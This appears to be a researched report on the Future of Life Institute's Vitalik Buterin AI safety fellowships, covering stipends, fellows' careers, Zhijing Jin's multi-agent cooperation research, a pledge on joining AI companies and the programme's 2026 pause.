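MATS's *Alan Chan* names Krueger, who is in FLI's faculty tier, and Nicolas Le Roux as Chan's doctoral advisers. Neither that page nor GovAI's biography of Chan mentions FLI, so his connection with Krueger may not be an example of the community at work. The two could have met through Mila or their shared interest in safety and joined the list separately, or Krueger could have told Chan about it.

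*IDs for AI Systems* also has community members among its ten authors, namely Chan, Krueger and Lewis Hammond, the Oxford researcher who is also in the researcher tier. Few people were working on the governance of AI agents in 2024, so they could easily have ended up on one paper without the community's help.

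## The Buterin Fellowships and the case of Zhijing Jin

Winners of the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships automatically became members of the community, and no other route to membership came with a salary. Zhijing Jin won a fellowship in 2022 as a doctoral student and is now a professor in the community's faculty tier, where applicants could look for a mentor.

### What the fellowships paid for

The Future of Life Institute funded two kinds of fellow on different terms.

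| | Doctoral fellow | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly stipend | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Tuition and fees | Covered | Not applicable |
| Duration | Five years, with extensions possible | Three years, renewed annually |
| Fund for travel, computing and other research costs | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The stipends total $200,000 for a doctoral student and $240,000 for a postdoc over the full term. These rates applied in the US, the UK and Canada. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, wrote that FLI would adjust them to local conditions elsewhere. FLI also refunded short-listed doctoral applicants' application fees for up to five programmes.

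A postdoc's mentor had to commit in writing to supporting the applicant's existential safety research, including by finding them office space and bringing them into the local research group, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. Doctoral students needed a similar confirmation from every adviser, but first-year students who had not yet chosen one needed only one professor willing to take them on. If a student later changed adviser, the funding continued only if the new adviser also confirmed their support.

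Signing required little of a professor and brought in a student funded by someone else, so the promise was probably better at excluding hostile supervisors than at identifying enthusiastic ones.

Usman Anwar, from the first class, had an adviser from the faculty tier, David Krueger. Anwar was working under him at Cambridge, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022), but may have found him without FLI's list.

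### Who applied and who won

FLI received almost 100 applications for the first class. According to Jones, a panel of 25 outside academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoc, so about one applicant in eleven succeeded.

On 11 December 2022, PabloAMC, one of the next year's reviewers, posted *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute AI existential risk program* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. PabloAMC wrote that most of the applications they had read were outstanding and that most came from a handful of universities. They concluded that FLI could expand the programme without lowering its standards.

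In the post, PabloAMC also credits FLI with an introduction to the researcher Victor Veitch, whom PabloAMC would probably not have met otherwise. The two applied together for a couple of postdoc grants before PabloAMC postponed the plan. This is better evidence of the community's effect than a shared affiliation, because someone involved attributes the connection to FLI. However, the introduction led to grant applications, not to a joint project.

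PabloAMC wrote the post to thank FLI and so was not a neutral judge. The author is probably Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, a member at the Complutense University of Madrid (Future of Life Institute, *Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares*), since the initials and the city match.

The winners also came from a narrow range of universities. As of October 2026, FLI's pages listed 21 fellows, including seven at Berkeley, four at Oxford, two at Stanford and two at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 2022 class had nine fellows, and no later class had more than four.

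### Jin's path to Toronto

Jin was already a doctoral student when she won the fellowship. She had a bachelor's degree from the University of Hong Kong and was working at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany and at ETH Zurich. She researched natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and combined it with causal inference, the study of how to distinguish causes from correlations. The Max Planck Institute announced the award on 4 May 2022 in *Zhijing Jin, Future of Life Institute, Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship* (2022).

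That autumn, Chen and Jin, two fellows from the first class, wrote a forum post recommending the programme to anyone suitable.

In July 2024, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced in *Zhijing Jin will become Assistant Professor at the University of Toronto* (2024) that Jin would start a post in computer science in 2025, with a research chair from the Canadian institute CIFAR. She was 26 when she accepted. She set up her group, the Jinesis AI Lab, in December 2024. According to its newsletter, it later had more than 50 active members, including undergraduates and research assistants in many countries. In July 2025 she was still a postdoc in Germany and an "incoming" professor in Toronto. The University of Toronto's page *Zhijing Jin* now lists her as an assistant professor who also holds a research post at the Max Planck Institute.

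On the Future of Life Institute's page *Zhijing Jin*, Jin says one reason she works on safety is the risk of catastrophe from misaligned superintelligent AI.

It is unclear how much of this she owes to the fellowship. FLI and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, split the cost equally for five of the eight doctoral fellows of 2022, including Jin. She had chosen her field and supervisors before the award. In *Beyond the Thesis with Zhijing Jin* (2025), an interview by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, she says she could not have developed her research agenda without the two supervisors ELLIS had brought together. She does not mention FLI, but the interviewer was from ELLIS and was asking about ELLIS. The fellowship probably gave her more freedom to work on safety, but she might well have become a professor without it.

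### A lake shared by five AI agents

The Future of Life Institute lists eleven papers by Jin and her collaborators among the fellowships' results. Some are about how language models behave in groups, which matters more as companies have many AI agents work together.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested whether agents could share a resource without using it up. In one version, five agents run by the same language model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses. A group survives if its stock lasts 12 months.

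If each agent takes 10 tons in the first month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills to 100. The group can repeat this all year, and each agent ends up with 120 tons. Taking 12 tons each looks only slightly greedier, but it empties the lake in three months:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
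| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent gets 32 tons in total, about a quarter of what it would have got if all had shown restraint. An agent can also lose out when it is the only greedy one. If one takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10, the lake recovers only to 80 tons, and each agent's safe limit falls from 10 tons to 8. If the whole group then keeps to 8, the greedy agent loses 22 tons over the other 11 months, more than the extra 10 it took in the first.

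The researchers tested 15 models on the lake and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most groups failed to keep the resource going for the full year, and even the best model succeeded in fewer than 54% of its runs. Groups did worse when the agents could not talk to each other.

Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the failures to the models not working out how their choices would affect the group later. Agents survived significantly longer when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, a form of moral reasoning called universalisation. But the prompt also told the agents the largest catch the lake could sustain, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate this themselves.

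### Reasoning models as free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, including Jin, found that models trained to reason at length before they answer did not cooperate better than other models. This suggests that poor foresight is not the whole problem.

They used a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. Suppose five players have 20 points each and the pot grows by half. If everyone contributes all their points, the pot grows from 100 to 150 and each player gets 30. If one player keeps their 20 points, the pot grows from 80 to 120 and everyone gets 24, so the free-rider finishes with 44. In the researchers' version, agents could also choose whether to join a group with sanctions, where members could spend their own points to reward cooperation or punish free-riding.

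Some conventional language models kept cooperation high throughout the game, while reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, had much more trouble doing so. Working out the best move for oneself is a different skill from keeping a group together, and in this game it can undermine cooperation.

The two games also give players different incentives. In the lake game, an agent that thinks far enough ahead has a selfish reason to hold back. In a single round of the public goods game, a selfish player always does better by keeping the points, and cooperation benefits that player only through its effect on later rounds. This may explain why better reasoning would help in the lake game but not in the public goods game. The models in both studies are well out of date, so the results are a poor guide to how current agents would score.

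### Where the other fellows went

The Future of Life Institute and its postdoc page listed these fellows in October 2026, with the universities in brackets.

| Class | Doctoral fellows | Postdocs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Usman Anwar (Cambridge), Stephen Casper (MIT), Xin Cynthia Chen (ETH Zurich), Erik Jenner, Erik Jones, Alexander Pan and Johannes Treutlein (Berkeley), Zhijing Jin (Toronto) | Nisan Stiennon (Berkeley) |
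| 2023 | Caspar Oesterheld (Carnegie Mellon), Kayo Yin (Berkeley) | Peter Park (MIT) |
| 2024 | Luke Bailey (Stanford), Angira Sharma (Oxford) | Ekdeep Singh Lubana (none given), Nandi Schoots (Oxford) |
| 2025 | Samyak Jain (Berkeley), Jared Moore (Stanford) | None |
| 2026 | Yawen Duan and Lisa Thiergart (Oxford), Joie Zhang (Washington) | None |

In August 2026 FLI listed only 15 doctoral fellows. It then added Zhang and Thiergart, who was second author on Turner's steering paper. It also changed Duan's entry from Cambridge and the class of 2023 to Oxford and the class of 2026, perhaps because Duan had postponed or restarted a doctorate.

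Jin is the only one of the 21 whom FLI's pages show in a later university post. Pan had moved to Meta by March 2026, but FLI still listed him at Berkeley. The seven doctoral fellows from 2024 onwards are probably still studying. For the other twelve, FLI's pages list either no institution or a university that may only have hosted the fellowship. That makes eight people at universities, one at a company, none known to be at a nonprofit, and twelve whose positions are unknown.

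The figure for companies is a minimum, since other entries may be as out of date as Pan's. It is also early to judge the programme. Five years of funding for the class of 2022 would run until 2027, so even some of the first doctoral fellows may still be students.

Three of the fellows, Casper, Chen and Anwar, each at a different university, helped write *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a critical survey of the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. The fellowship may have brought them together, but the survey had more than 30 authors and they could have joined separately.

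### The pledge to give away half of one's pay

FLI later added a condition to the fellowships that discouraged an obvious career move, joining certain AI companies. Fellows had to agree that if they did so within two years of finishing, they would donate half their gross pay every month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both them and FLI.

The condition covers companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and makes no exception for their safety teams.

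Half of gross pay can be much more than half of take-home pay. Someone who earns $20,000 a month and pays 30% in tax takes home $14,000. After donating $10,000, they would keep $7,000 if the donation were fully tax-deductible and $4,000 if it were not. The pledge sets no end date for the donations, but a fellow who waits two years before joining owes nothing.

FLI probably introduced the pledge between late 2023 and late 2025. Chen and Jin's 2022 post and mmfli's *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, the call for the following round, both describe the funding in detail but do not mention the pledge. It appears on FLI's pages for the rounds that closed in November 2025 and January 2026. Pan's class therefore seems to have applied without it.

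FLI gives two reasons. It wants a research community without financial conflicts of interest, and it considers a move from a fellowship to such a company "a net negative for humanity". The second reason follows from its wider view, set out in *Our Position on AI* (2024), that companies are developing the most advanced AI unsafely and without accountability. On this view, a safety team may help a company release stronger systems and look more responsible than it is.

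People who favour working inside the companies reply that some safety work can only be done there. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* announces a move to a job that no university could offer, helping to design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the written principles behind it. Turner's work on making Gemini resist jailbreaks needed access to Google's model. Academic safety research also depends on company staff. For example, some of the best evidence in Barez's paper on chain of thought came from experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI.

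Of FLI's two arguments, the one about conflicts of interest is more convincing. Someone who owns stock options in a company has a financial reason to judge its safety kindly, whatever good they do there. The pledge only halves that incentive, because a fellow can still keep half the options. The claim of net harm is harder to defend as a general rule, because it covers both researchers who find dangerous flaws before release and those whose work mainly makes a product easier to sell. FLI's fellowship pages offer no estimate that would settle the matter.

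### The pause in 2026

FLI paused fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026 to reassess the programme and said it had no timetable to share. FLI's *Fellowships* applies the pause to all three schemes, including one for doctoral students working on US-China AI governance. The notice concerns new applications and does not mention cuts to existing fellows' funding. In late October FLI's pages still gave no date for reopening.

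FLI has not said what prompted the review, but money may have been a factor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024, took in about $85,000, and drew the difference from its endowment. Each doctoral fellowship commits it to five years of payments.

Buterin's views are another possible explanation for the pause, though a weaker one. In March 2026 he publicly explained how his thinking on AI risk differed from FLI's, the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported in *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026). Neither he nor FLI is known to have connected these differences with the pause. His 2021 gift was unconditional, so a disagreement would not by itself have cut off the money.
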